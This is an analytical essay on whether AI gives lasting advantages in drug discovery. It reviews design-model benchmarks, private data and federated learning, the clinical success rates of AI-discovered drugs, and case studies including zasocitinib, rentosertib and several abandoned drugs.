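Laboratory tests of new designs are harder to pass from memory, because nobody knows the answers in advance. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), Chai Discovery tested up to 20 designs from its closed model Chai-2 for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound their targets, and half of the targets had at least one binder.

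About five months later, Stark, Faltings and colleagues (2025) introduced an open model in *BoltzGen*. They made 15 or fewer designs for each of nine proteins unlike any with a known binding partner, and found strong binders for six. With so few targets, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. We can't tell from these results which model is better, because the two teams chose different targets, but a free model was producing useful antibodies within half a year of the closed one.

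Boltz-2 has had a similar test on small molecules. The data accompanying Aspuru-Guzik's *Computational outputs for: Discovery of Nanomolar CDK2 Inhibitors Using Boltz-2* cover 10,000 possible molecules and the 57 that chemists made. Some of the 57 blocked CDK2, a protein involved in cell division, at nanomolar concentrations, making them potent enough to be good starting points for a drug. CDK2 is a fairly easy case, though, because the team could compare its molecules with 10,402 that other researchers had already tested on CDK2 and related proteins.

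Some companies announce hit rates without saying how many designs they tested. In pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, a founder of Basecamp Research claims a 97% hit rate for antibiotic designs, which could mean 29 successes out of 30 or 970 out of 1,000.

### Private data

Drug companies own measurements that public models were not trained on, including structures of their own molecules and records of compounds that failed. Public models do worst where public data are scarce, so these archives are the most likely source of a lasting lead. A rival can copy an algorithm from a paper or work it out independently, but it would have to repeat years of experiments to reproduce an archive.

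Experts disagree about whether private data explain IsoDDE's results. Diego del Alamo of Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to obtain drug companies' private structures, so outsiders can't tell how much these contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, told Scientific American that he doubted private data were essential, because his team was still making gains with data already available.

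Many people in the industry think data matter more than models. Ramy Farid, chief executive of the software company Schrödinger, told pharmaphorum that the algorithms are "all open source and the same". IsoDDE seems to contradict that claim. Farid also doubts that any archive of experiments could be large enough for chemistry, because the number of possible molecules is practically infinite. His company instead produces training data by simulating physics, and it has a commercial interest in this view. Garry Pairaudeau, who founded the AI drug company DaltonTx, thinks a firm's skill in using a model matters more than the model itself.

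If leadership does depend on data, AI companies will need access to the data that drug companies own. For example, the trade publication GEN reports in *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery* that Chai has agreed to build Pfizer a custom model using Pfizer's data. The model might give Pfizer an edge over other drug companies, but Chai could not offer the same edge to anyone else without Pfizer's permission.

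Drug companies can also use a method called federated learning to learn from each other's data without exchanging it. A coordinator sends every company the same model. Each company trains its copy on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers, so no company sees another's molecules. The coordinator averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it out again, and the cycle repeats many times.

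In 2025, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex agreed to use federated learning to improve OpenFold3 with their private structures, using software from Apheris. Eli Lilly's TuneLab also uses federated learning, but it centres on Lilly. Smaller biotechs get access to models Lilly built with its own data and contribute training data in return.

In MELLODDY, an earlier European project, ten drug companies jointly trained models to predict the activity of small molecules from more than 2.6 billion private measurements. Heyndrickx and colleagues (2023), in *MELLODDY*, found that every company's predictions improved, with the largest gains in safety and in how the body processes a drug, but that the benefit of adding more data gradually levelled off. If the same is true of structural data, the company with the largest archive would have only a modest advantage over rivals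 that pooled theirs. But TuneLab might strengthen Lilly's lead, since Lilly could combine what it learns from many partners with an archive that none of them can match.

### General-purpose models

A frontier lab might lead in drug design without having the best co-folding model, if its general-purpose AI were the best at using other people's tools. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction with Claude Science, which connects its Claude models to existing scientific software, including specialised drug-design models. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told pharmaphorum that within a few years a handful of people with AI agents could run ten or twenty drug programmes.

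Leads among general-purpose AI models are also short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. At release, other major open-weight models lagged by between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from its own index that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

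The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

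Unreleased or restricted models matter particularly in biology. Kauderer-Abrams says that Claude Science uses Anthropic's Opus model for biology rather than the more advanced Fable because Fable has extra safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. A lab that used its most capable model for its own drug research while giving customers a weaker one would have a larger lead than public comparisons show.

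How long such leads last depends partly on where progress comes from. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. This should help followers, since ideas are easier to copy than data centres. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If labs need it to find better algorithms, the richest ones may keep finding them first.

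### Better scores and better medicines

None of these benchmarks measures whether a drug helps patients. Co-folding tests measure whether a model puts atoms in the right place, and hit rates measure the share of tested molecules that bind to a target. IsoDDE's correlation of 0.85 is between predicted and measured binding, so it can't be compared with the predictive validities in Scannell and Bosley's model, which concern results in patients.

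Rohan Ganesh, who invests in AI drug companies, told GEN that an accurate model is "meaningless" if it does not change the pace or probability of success in the clinic. Isomorphic Labs has some of the best published benchmark scores but no clinical results yet. When it announced new funding in November 2026, the company reported positive preclinical results and said human trials had not yet begun.

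Clinical evidence will take far longer to arrive than any of these models has held a lead. At the average pace that Sertkaya and colleagues measured, a molecule designed with IsoDDE in February 2026 would finish Phase 2 in about May 2032. By then, Isomorphic and its rivals would probably have replaced their models several times, so a good result would show only that IsoDDE had been valuable in 2026.

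## Success rates of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

So far, AI-discovered drugs have passed Phase 1 more often than other drugs and Phase 2 about as often, but only a few dozen have finished Phase 1 and only about ten have finished Phase 2. These results reflect old technology. At the average pace in Sertkaya and colleagues' data, a drug that finished Phase 2 at the end of 2023 would have entered the laboratory stage in about September 2017, more than six years before AlphaFold 3 came out.

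### The first count

Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published the first count of trial outcomes in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024). *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes their method. They screened more than 100 AI-native biotechs and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015, about half of them for cancer. A drug qualified if AI had helped find its target, design its molecule or identify a new use for it. By the end of 2023, 24 of the drugs had finished Phase 1, 21 of them successfully. Ten had finished Phase 2, four of them successfully.

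Those results give success rates of 87.5% in Phase 1 and 40% in Phase 2, but the rates would change noticeably if one or two drugs had had a different outcome. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of long-run success rates that fit a result reasonably well, is about 68% to 97% for Phase 1 and about 12% to 74% for Phase 2.

The Phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck, though AI need not be the cause. *Redefining drug discovery*, a 2026 review, gives the historical range of Phase 1 success rates as 40 to 65%. Even if AI-discovered drugs had a true success rate of 65%, the top of that range, a group of 24 would produce 21 or more successes only about once in 75 tries.

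The Phase 2 result, four successes from ten drugs, is consistent both with AI having no effect on the success rate and with AI doubling it. If AI made no difference and the true rate was 28.9%, the industry average that BIO reports, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time. If AI had doubled the rate to 57.8%, ten drugs would produce four or fewer successes about a fifth of the time. A group of about 20 drugs would usually be enough to detect a doubling, but it would take about 140 to distinguish a true rate of 40% from one of 29%.

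Commentators disagree about whether 40% is good, partly because they compare it with different averages. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical Phase 2 average at about 40% and reports no improvement. The data company PitchBook found an improvement when it compared the same 40% with an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The 40% figure is based on ten drugs, which are too few to settle the disagreement.

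### From two phases to a doubling

Jayatunga and colleagues projected that a drug's chance of passing all the clinical phases would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. According to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, they combined their own rates for Phases 1 and 2 with historical rates for Phase 3. They therefore assumed that an AI-discovered drug that passes Phase 2 will do as well in Phase 3 as any other drug.

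BIO's rates give a similar answer. Multiplying the AI-discovered drugs' 87.5% for Phase 1 and 40% for Phase 2 by BIO's 57.8% for Phase 3 and 90.6% for regulatory review gives an overall success rate of 18.3%, compared with 7.9% for ordinary drugs. Most of the gain comes from Phase 1, since the result is still 13.2% with BIO's ordinary Phase 2 rate in place of the 40%.

But the projection is very uncertain. Using the low ends of both confidence intervals gives about 4%, and using the high ends gives about 38%. Neither extreme is likely, since the estimates for both phases would have to be off in the same direction, but the range includes success rates below the industry's as well as rates several times higher.

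The Phase 3 assumption could be wrong in either direction. If AI has picked better targets, its drugs should also do better than average in Phase 3. They should do worse than average if some of the four Phase 2 successes came from small trials that went well by chance.

### A comparison among small companies

Jayatunga and colleagues compared AI-native biotechs with the whole industry, including large companies, so some of the Phase 1 advantage they found could come from company size. A small company with one drug has a strong reason to push it into Phase 2, while a large company can drop a mediocre drug and develop a better one. The IQVIA Institute's 2026 analysis addressed this problem, according to Roland, by comparing AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. The institute also checked that each AI-enabled programme had really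 used AI.

Over the latest three-year period, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage over the comparison group. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI-enabled programmes had completed Phase 3 for analysis.

Roland argues that equal results in Phase 2 are encouraging. If AI only helped weak drugs pass Phase 1, more of them would fail in Phase 2, erasing the earlier gain. That did not happen, so the Phase 1 gain should lead to more approvals. If the comparison group passed Phase 1 at BIO's average of 52%, AI-enabled drugs would be about 1.4 times as likely to reach the market.

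This is a sound argument, but Roland gives neither the comparison group's success rate nor the number of drugs, saying only that the AI group was "relatively small". The uncertainty depends heavily on that number. If 15 of 20 drugs succeeded, the 95% interval would run from 51% to 91%, which would be consistent with no advantage. If 75 of 100 succeeded, it would run from 65% to 83%. In a small group, Phase 2 success rates could also appear "about equal" despite a real rise or fall.

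The IQVIA Institute found no change in industry-wide success rates. This is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because AI-enabled programmes are still a small part of the total. If they made up 5% of the drugs finishing Phase 1 and succeeded 23 percentage points more often than the rest, they would raise the industry's average by just over one point, which ordinary variation could easily hide. An IQVIA release on Business Wire reported that success rates in Phases 1 and 2 fell in 2024 while the Phase 3 rate rose. Because the averages vary from year to year, comparing AI-enabled drugs with other drugs from the same years is more reliable than comparing them with a historical average.

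### What gets counted

The newest count is *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, which Haque and colleagues presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey of the field, it found that 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials by 1 December 2025. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. These figures do not measure how many drugs succeeded.

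| Count | Period | Drugs entering trials | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues | 2015 to 2023 | 75 | 21 of 24 succeeded | 4 of 10 succeeded |
| IQVIA Institute | Latest three years | Not given | 75% succeeded | About the same as similar companies |
| Haque and colleagues | To December 2025 | 117 | 60 finished | 8 finished |

Haque and colleagues' count ends two years after Jayatunga and colleagues' but has fewer drugs that finished Phase 2, so the two teams must have included different drugs or defined finishing a phase differently. Other counts differ even more. Jayatunga and colleagues found 67 drugs in trials in 2023, while the industry tracker Medspark, cited by IntuitionLabs, found only about two dozen AI-designed programmes in trials in late 2023 and more than 173 in early 2026.

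No official list exists to check these counts against, because trial registries do not record whether AI helped discover a drug. It is also hard to decide which drugs count as AI-discovered, because people did much of the work on every drug so far, as the Oxford scientist Charlotte Deane points out in Human Progress' *How AI Uncovers New Ways to Tackle Difficult Diseases*. IntuitionLabs relies on the developer's claim that AI did a substantial part of the discovery.

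A company's description of itself as AI-driven can also mislead. McKinsey's *AI in biopharma research*, an earlier survey of nearly 270 AI-driven companies, found that those with new drugs in trials had mostly licensed them from others or developed them by traditional methods. Counting every drug an AI company owns would therefore include many that AI did not discover, and pull the measured success rate towards that of conventionally discovered drugs.

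Including old drugs with new uses probably raises the Phase 1 success rate. These drugs have often been through a safety trial already, so their developers know roughly what dose people can tolerate. A high Phase 1 success rate among them would be weak evidence of AI's ability to design molecules.

### Failures that go missing

*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (Niazi, 2026) lists reliance on company disclosures as a weakness of the first count. Companies usually announce a success quickly, but they can leave a struggling trial open for years or end it without publishing results.

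In 2023, the AI drug company Exscientia stopped developing a cancer drug before its trial had reported any data. Exscientia did not describe this as a failure (MedCity News, 2023), and a count of finished trials might leave the drug out. But the company had concluded that the drug would struggle to reach a suitable therapeutic index, the margin between a dose that helps and one that harms. That sounds much more like a problem with the drug than a change of business strategy.

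A few cases like this would substantially lower the estimated success rate. If Jayatunga and colleagues had missed three Phase 1 failures, the true record would be 21 successes out of 27, or 78%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval would then be 58%, which is within the historical range.

The study's count of failures probably leaves out few drugs that companies had openly abandoned. Of its 75 drugs, 67 were still in trials in 2023, so eight had left. The study lists nine failures, three in Phase 1 and six in Phase 2. The extra failure may be a drug that failed in one disease and continued in another. Stalled trials are a greater concern, because a stalled drug still counts as being in trials.

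Some recorded failures may also make AI look worse than it is. Dropping a safe drug because a competitor has a better one, for example, doesn't show that AI designed a bad molecule. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that Phase 1 failures often came from business decisions rather than technical problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* mentions competition and company strategy as reasons for dropping drugs, and finds that AI-discovered drugs progress through trials at about the same rate as others. But drugs discovered without AI also fail for business reasons, so excluding these failures only for AI-discovered drugs would bias the comparison.

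### Better molecules or easier targets

If the Phase 1 advantage is real, the obvious explanation is that AI designs better molecules. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, point out that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on its target helps patients. If AI improved molecules but not the choice of targets, it would produce the pattern seen in both counts. Twenty-four drugs are too few to support Santoro's claim in ProMarket that AI has "largely conquered" the problem of bad molecules.

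*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an objection from Bender and colleagues, who think AI companies may simply have chosen easier problems. Most of the companies' programmes involve well-understood biology and chemistry, where surprises about safety are less likely. If earlier drugs have shown that people can tolerate having a protein blocked, the next drug that blocks it has a better chance of passing Phase 1, whether or not AI designed it. The same objection applies to the IQVIA Institute's cohort, because the largest group of programmes in it used AI to design molecules for known targets.

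The Phase 2 results are a weak point in Bender and colleagues' explanation. If earlier drugs had shown that acting on a target helps patients, new drugs for that target should also do well in Phase 2, but the AI-discovered drugs were only about average there. The explanation could still hold if the targets were well understood and safe to block but not proven in the disease under study. The first count has too few Phase 2 results to settle this.

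A better test would be to compare AI-discovered drugs with others that act on the same targets, but outsiders would currently struggle to do this. *AI Drug Discovery*, an earlier BCG study of the pipelines of 24 AI-native companies, found detailed information on targets for only about a quarter of the programmes.

The mix of diseases is less likely to explain the Phase 1 result. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, cancer drugs are about half as likely as the average drug to reach the market, so a cohort with so many of them should have done worse than average overall. Still, success in cancer may not carry over to other diseases. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a 2026 review, attributes the large number of AI cancer programmes to the plentiful data on kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs block. AI may do less well where data are scarcer, as co-folding models do on unfamiliar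 proteins.

None of these explanations rules out better results from newer AI. At the average pace Sertkaya and colleagues report, even a drug that finished Phase 1 at the end of 2025 would have entered the laboratory stage around the end of 2021. AI companies often move faster, but few of their drugs in these counts can have benefited from models released since 2024.

### Many companies and one company

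If AI does raise Phase 1 success from about 52% to 75%, patients will benefit, and companies that use AI will gain on those that do not. But the winner-takes-all claim holds only if one AI owner does better than the others, and these studies cannot show that because they put all the AI users in one group.

The companies in that group are mostly small. Haque and colleagues' 117 drugs came from 63 companies, an average of fewer than two each. If dozens of companies can achieve the same Phase 1 advantage with different AI systems, a large drug company can probably buy or build a similar system, and no single owner gains a lead over the others.

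An average success rate can also obscure one company that does much better than the rest. If one company had a fifth of the AI-enabled drugs and 95% of them passed Phase 1, while 70% of the other companies' drugs did, the group's average would still be 75%. These counts are consistent with that possibility. A company that was better at choosing targets would be even harder to identify, because its advantage would appear mostly in Phase 2, where the whole field has few results so far.

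No AI company has finished enough trials to show that its drugs succeed more often than a competitor's. Insilico Medicine, among the most active, had started three Phase 2 trials by April 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. If one company's Phase 2 success rate were 58% and another's were 29%, each would have to finish about 45 Phase 2 programmes to show the difference reliably. A company that finished five a year would need nine years.

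## What happened to individual AI-discovered drugs

According to AIAIAI.FYI, no AI-discovered drug had received full FDA approval by 18 November 2026, and Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is the closest. Insilico Medicine's lung drug rentosertib and Generate Biomedicines' asthma antibody GB-0895 are in Phase 3. Other drugs that once attracted as much attention have failed.

AI played a different role in the discovery of each of these drugs, which trial counts don't show. Its clearest success so far has been in improving molecules for targets that researchers already understood, which is also the easiest kind of success for rivals to repeat.

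### How Nimbus designed zasocitinib

In psoriasis, an overactive immune system produces thick, itchy patches of skin. Part of the immune signal behind this passes through TYK2, an enzyme inside immune cells that responds to interleukin-23 (IL-23) and several other messenger proteins. TYK2 is closely related to JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, and drugs that block those enzymes can cause heart problems and blood clots, so a good TYK2 drug has to avoid blocking them. This is hard to do at the active site, where most earlier drugs bind, because that site is almost identical in all four enzymes.

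Nimbus worked on the problem from 2016 with the software company Schrödinger, which described the project in *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024). Their main tool was free energy perturbation, a physics simulation that gradually turns one molecule into another, once inside the protein's pocket and once in water. The difference between the two energy changes shows which molecule binds more tightly. The team drew up 4,000 possible molecules and simulated how strongly they would bind to TYK2 and its relatives, and how well they would dissolve. Chemists then made 46 of them, and nine met the project's criteria.

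The best molecule from this work still blocked JAK1 and JAK3 more than the team wanted. Then researchers at Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a drug could be far more selective if it bound a different part of TYK2, the regulatory domain. Nimbus switched to that site and screened 2.4 million commercially available compounds by computer. The team found three promising families and chose one partly because it resembled a structure Bristol Myers Squibb had published. Within two years of the switch, Nimbus had the molecule that became zasocitinib.

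The company Nimbus was trying to beat supplied the idea for the site and some of the chemistry, and the simulations helped Nimbus improve on both.

Computation did not make Nimbus fast or cheap in its early years. Keiper, its former chief executive, recalls that the company initially planned to produce five candidates in two years for $10 million. It produced one in five years for $50 million.

*New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis* describes a Phase 2 trial in which Nimbus tested zasocitinib in 259 patients. After 12 weeks, psoriasis severity had fallen by at least three-quarters in 67% of patients on the highest dose, compared with 6% on placebo. A bidding war followed, and Takeda bought the drug in late 2022 for $4 billion upfront and $2 billion in milestones, according to Timmerman Report's *Computation, Chemistry & Culture For Drug Discovery* (2026).

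### Why zasocitinib beat Sotyktu

Takeda tested zasocitinib directly against Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, the first-in-class drug, in 606 adults with moderate to severe psoriasis. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which pill. In the full results, which Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026*, 36.5% of the zasocitinib group and 13.9% of the Sotyktu group had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. Severity fell by at least 90% in 62.5% of the zasocitinib group and 34.0% of the Sotyktu group.

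This result is much firmer evidence than any of the success rates for AI-discovered drugs as a group. With about 300 patients on each drug, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of patients with clear skin runs from about 16 to 29 percentage points. For every four or five patients who took zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu, one more had clear skin. Zasocitinib had already beaten Otezla, an older pill from Amgen (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

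The trial's principal investigator explains the result in Stein Gold (2026), *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (deucravacitinib is Sotyktu's chemical name). Zasocitinib is more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for the three JAK enzymes, while Sotyktu is about 87 times as selective. Zasocitinib also blocks IL-23 for the full 24 hours between pills, while Sotyktu blocks it for just under five hours. The two differences may be connected. According to BioPharma Dive, Nimbus had long argued that patients could safely take higher doses of a more selective drug. Takeda's modelling, reported in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, suggests that the usual dose of zasocitinib blocks about 91% of TYK2 activity over a day, compared with 24% for Sotyktu.

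The million-fold figure comes from measurements on isolated proteins. Schrödinger's data imply that in human blood cells, zasocitinib is at least 6,000 times as potent against TYK2 as against JAK2, which is still a very large advantage.

If this explanation is right, computation deserves credit, because Nimbus used the simulations largely to improve selectivity. But the trial compared only one dose of each drug, so it can't separate the effect of a better molecule from that of a better dose. Zasocitinib caused acne slightly more often than Sotyktu did, though most cases were mild or moderate.

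### Whether zasocitinib is an AI drug

Takeda has promoted the AI label for zasocitinib. Graham Heap, who leads the programme, told Dermatology Times that AI lets researchers "massively increase the throughput" of compounds they design and screen. BioSpace describes the pill as "designed with AI", and the 2026 review *Advancing therapeutic frontiers* calls it "AI-designed".

The drug's designers describe it differently. Schrödinger never mentions AI or machine learning in its account of the project. The abstract of the 2023 discovery paper, which Proteopedia reproduces, credits "computational physics-based predictions". Nimbus's head of research declined the AI label, noting that the compound dates from 2020.

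A physics simulation calculates how atoms should behave from known forces, while a machine-learning model finds patterns in examples. Companies now often combine them, which makes the label "AI-discovered" harder to apply. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, told Hunterbrook's *Schrödinger* that the hype once annoyed him so much that he avoided the words "ML and AI", but he has since embraced both.

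Nimbus's reluctance seems justified. Machine learning helped its chemists sort through compounds, but the designers mostly credit physics. If zasocitinib still counts as AI-discovered, the first FDA approval of such a drug could come by mid-March 2027. Otherwise, the first approval probably won't come until the end of the decade.

Who could use the software matters more to the winner-takes-all claim than the label does. Schrödinger says that all of the 20 largest drug companies by revenue, which include Bristol Myers Squibb, are its customers. Nimbus therefore beat Bristol Myers Squibb with software that Bristol Myers Squibb could also buy. Nimbus did have unusually good access, because Schrödinger co-founded it and supplied scientists and computing power as well as software. That may have been an advantage, but it came from a close partnership rather than exclusive technology.

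### The next psoriasis pills

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, Sotyktu will have been the only drug in its class in the US for about four and a half years. Yet its sales were only $156 million in the first half of 2026, even with help from a new approval in psoriatic arthritis, pharmaphorum reports. Mixed results in lupus have since lowered hopes of a larger market, according to pharmaphorum's *BMS posts mixed data for Sotyktu in lupus* (2026). Zasocitinib therefore faces a weak leader, which is easier to overtake than a drug that doctors already prescribe widely.

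Zasocitinib may have much less time before its own rivals arrive. Alumis, a California company, reported positive Phase 3 results for another TYK2 pill, envudeucitinib, in January 2026, within weeks of Takeda's first Phase 3 results. In November, nomelcitinib, a third challenger to Sotyktu, beat placebo in Phase 3 with no new safety problems, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *In topline phase 3 results, nomelcitinib improved PASI 90 and PGA 0/1* (2026).

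Takeda's first Phase 3 results for zasocitinib came 15 months before the expected FDA decision. At the same pace, nomelcitinib could reach the US market in early 2028, less than a year after zasocitinib, if its owner seeks US approval. It would take about four months longer without the priority review that the FDA has given Takeda.

More TYK2 drugs may follow. *A novel highly selective allosteric inhibitor of tyrosine kinase 2 (TYK2)* describes a molecule from the Chinese company Qilu that binds the same regulatory domain as zasocitinib. The paper's evidence comes from the laboratory, and many molecules at that stage never become medicines, but it shows that another company besides Nimbus could design a selective TYK2 inhibitor.

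Competition also comes from outside the class. Johnson & Johnson's icotrokinra is a pill that blocks the receptor for IL-23, one step earlier in the same chain of signals. It also beat Sotyktu in Phase 3, and patients in one of its trials kept hard-to-treat areas such as the scalp clear for about two years. Patients can also take injected antibodies. Stein Gold thinks zasocitinib works about as well as the older antibodies, which would make it attractive to people who dislike needles but would not drive the antibodies off the market.

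Zasocitinib beat Sotyktu, but that does not show how it would compare with any of these newer drugs. Takeda's patents on zasocitinib won't keep the newer drugs off the market. Their developers also start with advantages that Nimbus lacked, including Takeda's proof that blocking TYK2 for the whole day clears more skin.

Takeda could still build a strong position. A rival pill now has to match zasocitinib, which clears the skin completely in more than a third of patients. Takeda is also running a Phase 3 trial in psoriatic arthritis and Phase 2 trials in Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis and two skin conditions. If several of these trials succeed, far more doctors could prescribe zasocitinib, and rivals would need years of trials to catch up. Some analysts expect annual sales of up to $5 billion if the FDA approves more uses.

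Even that would be only about 0.3% of the world drug market. The success would also be Takeda's, and Takeda bought zasocitinib after the design work was finished and didn't need a lead in AI to do so.

### Rentosertib and a target chosen by AI

Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can discover, because Insilico says its AI found the target as well as the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and gradually makes breathing harder. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, according to a lead investigator, nobody had previously linked the target, an enzyme called TNIK, to fibrosis.

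Xu and colleagues published the Phase 2a results for rentosertib in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Mainly to assess safety, they randomly assigned 71 patients in China to placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Side effects of any kind occurred in 12 of the 17 patients on placebo and 15 of the 18 on the highest single daily dose. Serious side effects caused by the treatment were uncommon, but some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

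The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The rise is striking because existing drugs generally only slow the loss of lung capacity.

The groups were very small, though. The 95% confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. Combining them gives a rough interval of −10 to 250 millilitres for the difference. The true benefit could be large or close to nothing, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

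The Phase 3 trial should settle this, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient. The company plans to enrol about 320 people at 47 centres in China and compare rentosertib with placebo for a year. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3, but three years would be September 2029, a month before those results are due. Approval in 2030 is more realistic, and it might come in China before the US.

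If rentosertib succeeds, Insilico will own a first-in-class drug for which AI both identified the target and designed the molecule, which no company has yet achieved. It will still compete with Boehringer Ingelheim's two drugs for the disease, nintedanib and the newer nerandomilast, and with generic versions of a third, pirfenidone. Rivals have also known about TNIK since the *Nature Medicine* paper at the latest, so by 2030 they will have had at least four years to design their own molecules. But a cautious company would wait for Insilico to prove the target first, which could give Insilico a longer lead than Sotyktu had.

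Generate Biomedicines has taken less biological risk with GB-0895. The antibody blocks TSLP, a protein that promotes airway inflammation. Amgen and AstraZeneca already sell an antibody against TSLP for severe asthma. Generate says it used AI to make its antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. Patients would need an injection every six months, compared with every four weeks for the existing drug.

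Generate plans to enrol 786 people in each of two Phase 3 trials and expects the main results in late 2028 or early 2029. It treated its first Phase 3 patient in January 2026, eight months before Insilico, but Insilico calls its own trial the world's first Phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. Both companies' claims to be first can be true only because AI improved Generate's drug and, by Insilico's account, originated Insilico's.

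### Drugs that companies abandoned

Four of the best-known failures happened for different reasons. The last column of the table is a judgement, because companies rarely publish enough data to establish the cause.

| Drug and developer | Disease | What AI contributed | What happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed a molecule for a known target | Missed the developers' criteria in Phase 1 | Molecule |
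| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Identified the target | Safe in Phase 2a, but did not relieve itching or inflammation | Target |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Identified the target | Did not get past an early trial | Target |
| REC-994, Recursion | Abnormal blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for an existing molecule | Safe in Phase 2, but early signs of benefit did not last | Wrong treatment for the disease |

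DSP-1181 attracted attention in 2020 as one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter human trials. Exscientia said the design work took less than a year, compared with a typical four or five. Sumitomo later dropped the drug and gave few details, so "molecule" is the least certain judgement in the table. The only certain part is that a Phase 1 trial in healthy people could not have shown whether the target was right.

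BenevolentAI's eczema cream is a clearer case. Patients tolerated it well, but it relieved their symptoms no more than placebo did. The simplest explanation is that the proteins it blocks, Trk receptors, do not matter enough in eczema. But the result would have been the same if the cream had not reached the right part of the skin, which would be a problem with the molecule or its delivery.

Verge looked for its target in tissue from people who had died of ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. This approach should avoid some of the problems of animal models. But tissue from the end of a disease can contain the effects of the disease as well as its causes, and blocking the effects would not help. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts VRG50635 among the field's high-profile setbacks.

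Recursion found REC-994 by using software to search images of cells for compounds that made diseased cells look like healthy ones. In the Phase 2 trial, brain scans suggested an improvement on the higher dose, but longer follow-up did not confirm it. Recursion stopped work on the drug in May 2025, when it also cut several other programmes to save money. A richer company might have run another trial, so business considerations played some part, but the disappointing scan results had already removed the main reason to continue.

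In three of the four cases, AI seems to have picked the wrong target or the wrong use. Zasocitinib succeeded against a target that Bristol Myers Squibb had already tested in patients. This contrast fits the trial counts, where the advantage appeared only in Phase 1. Rentosertib is the main reason to think that AI might also be able to choose targets.

Exscientia and BenevolentAI were among the leaders in AI drug design when their drugs entered trials, but neither turned that lead into an approved medicine, let alone into profits that could pay for the next generation of models. BenevolentAI lost much of its market value after its setbacks, and Recursion bought Exscientia in 2024, as Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI in Drug Discovery*.

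### How much a few cases can prove

One good trial of zasocitinib was enough to show that a drug designed largely by computer can clearly beat a first-in-class drug made by a much larger company. It also showed that computation can do more than save time in the laboratory.

The Nimbus case does not show how much the simulations helped. Chemists have often improved on a first-in-class drug by traditional methods, and Nimbus had Bristol Myers Squibb's published work to build on. Nobody has run a fair test, which would need many pairs of similar projects, one with the software and one without.

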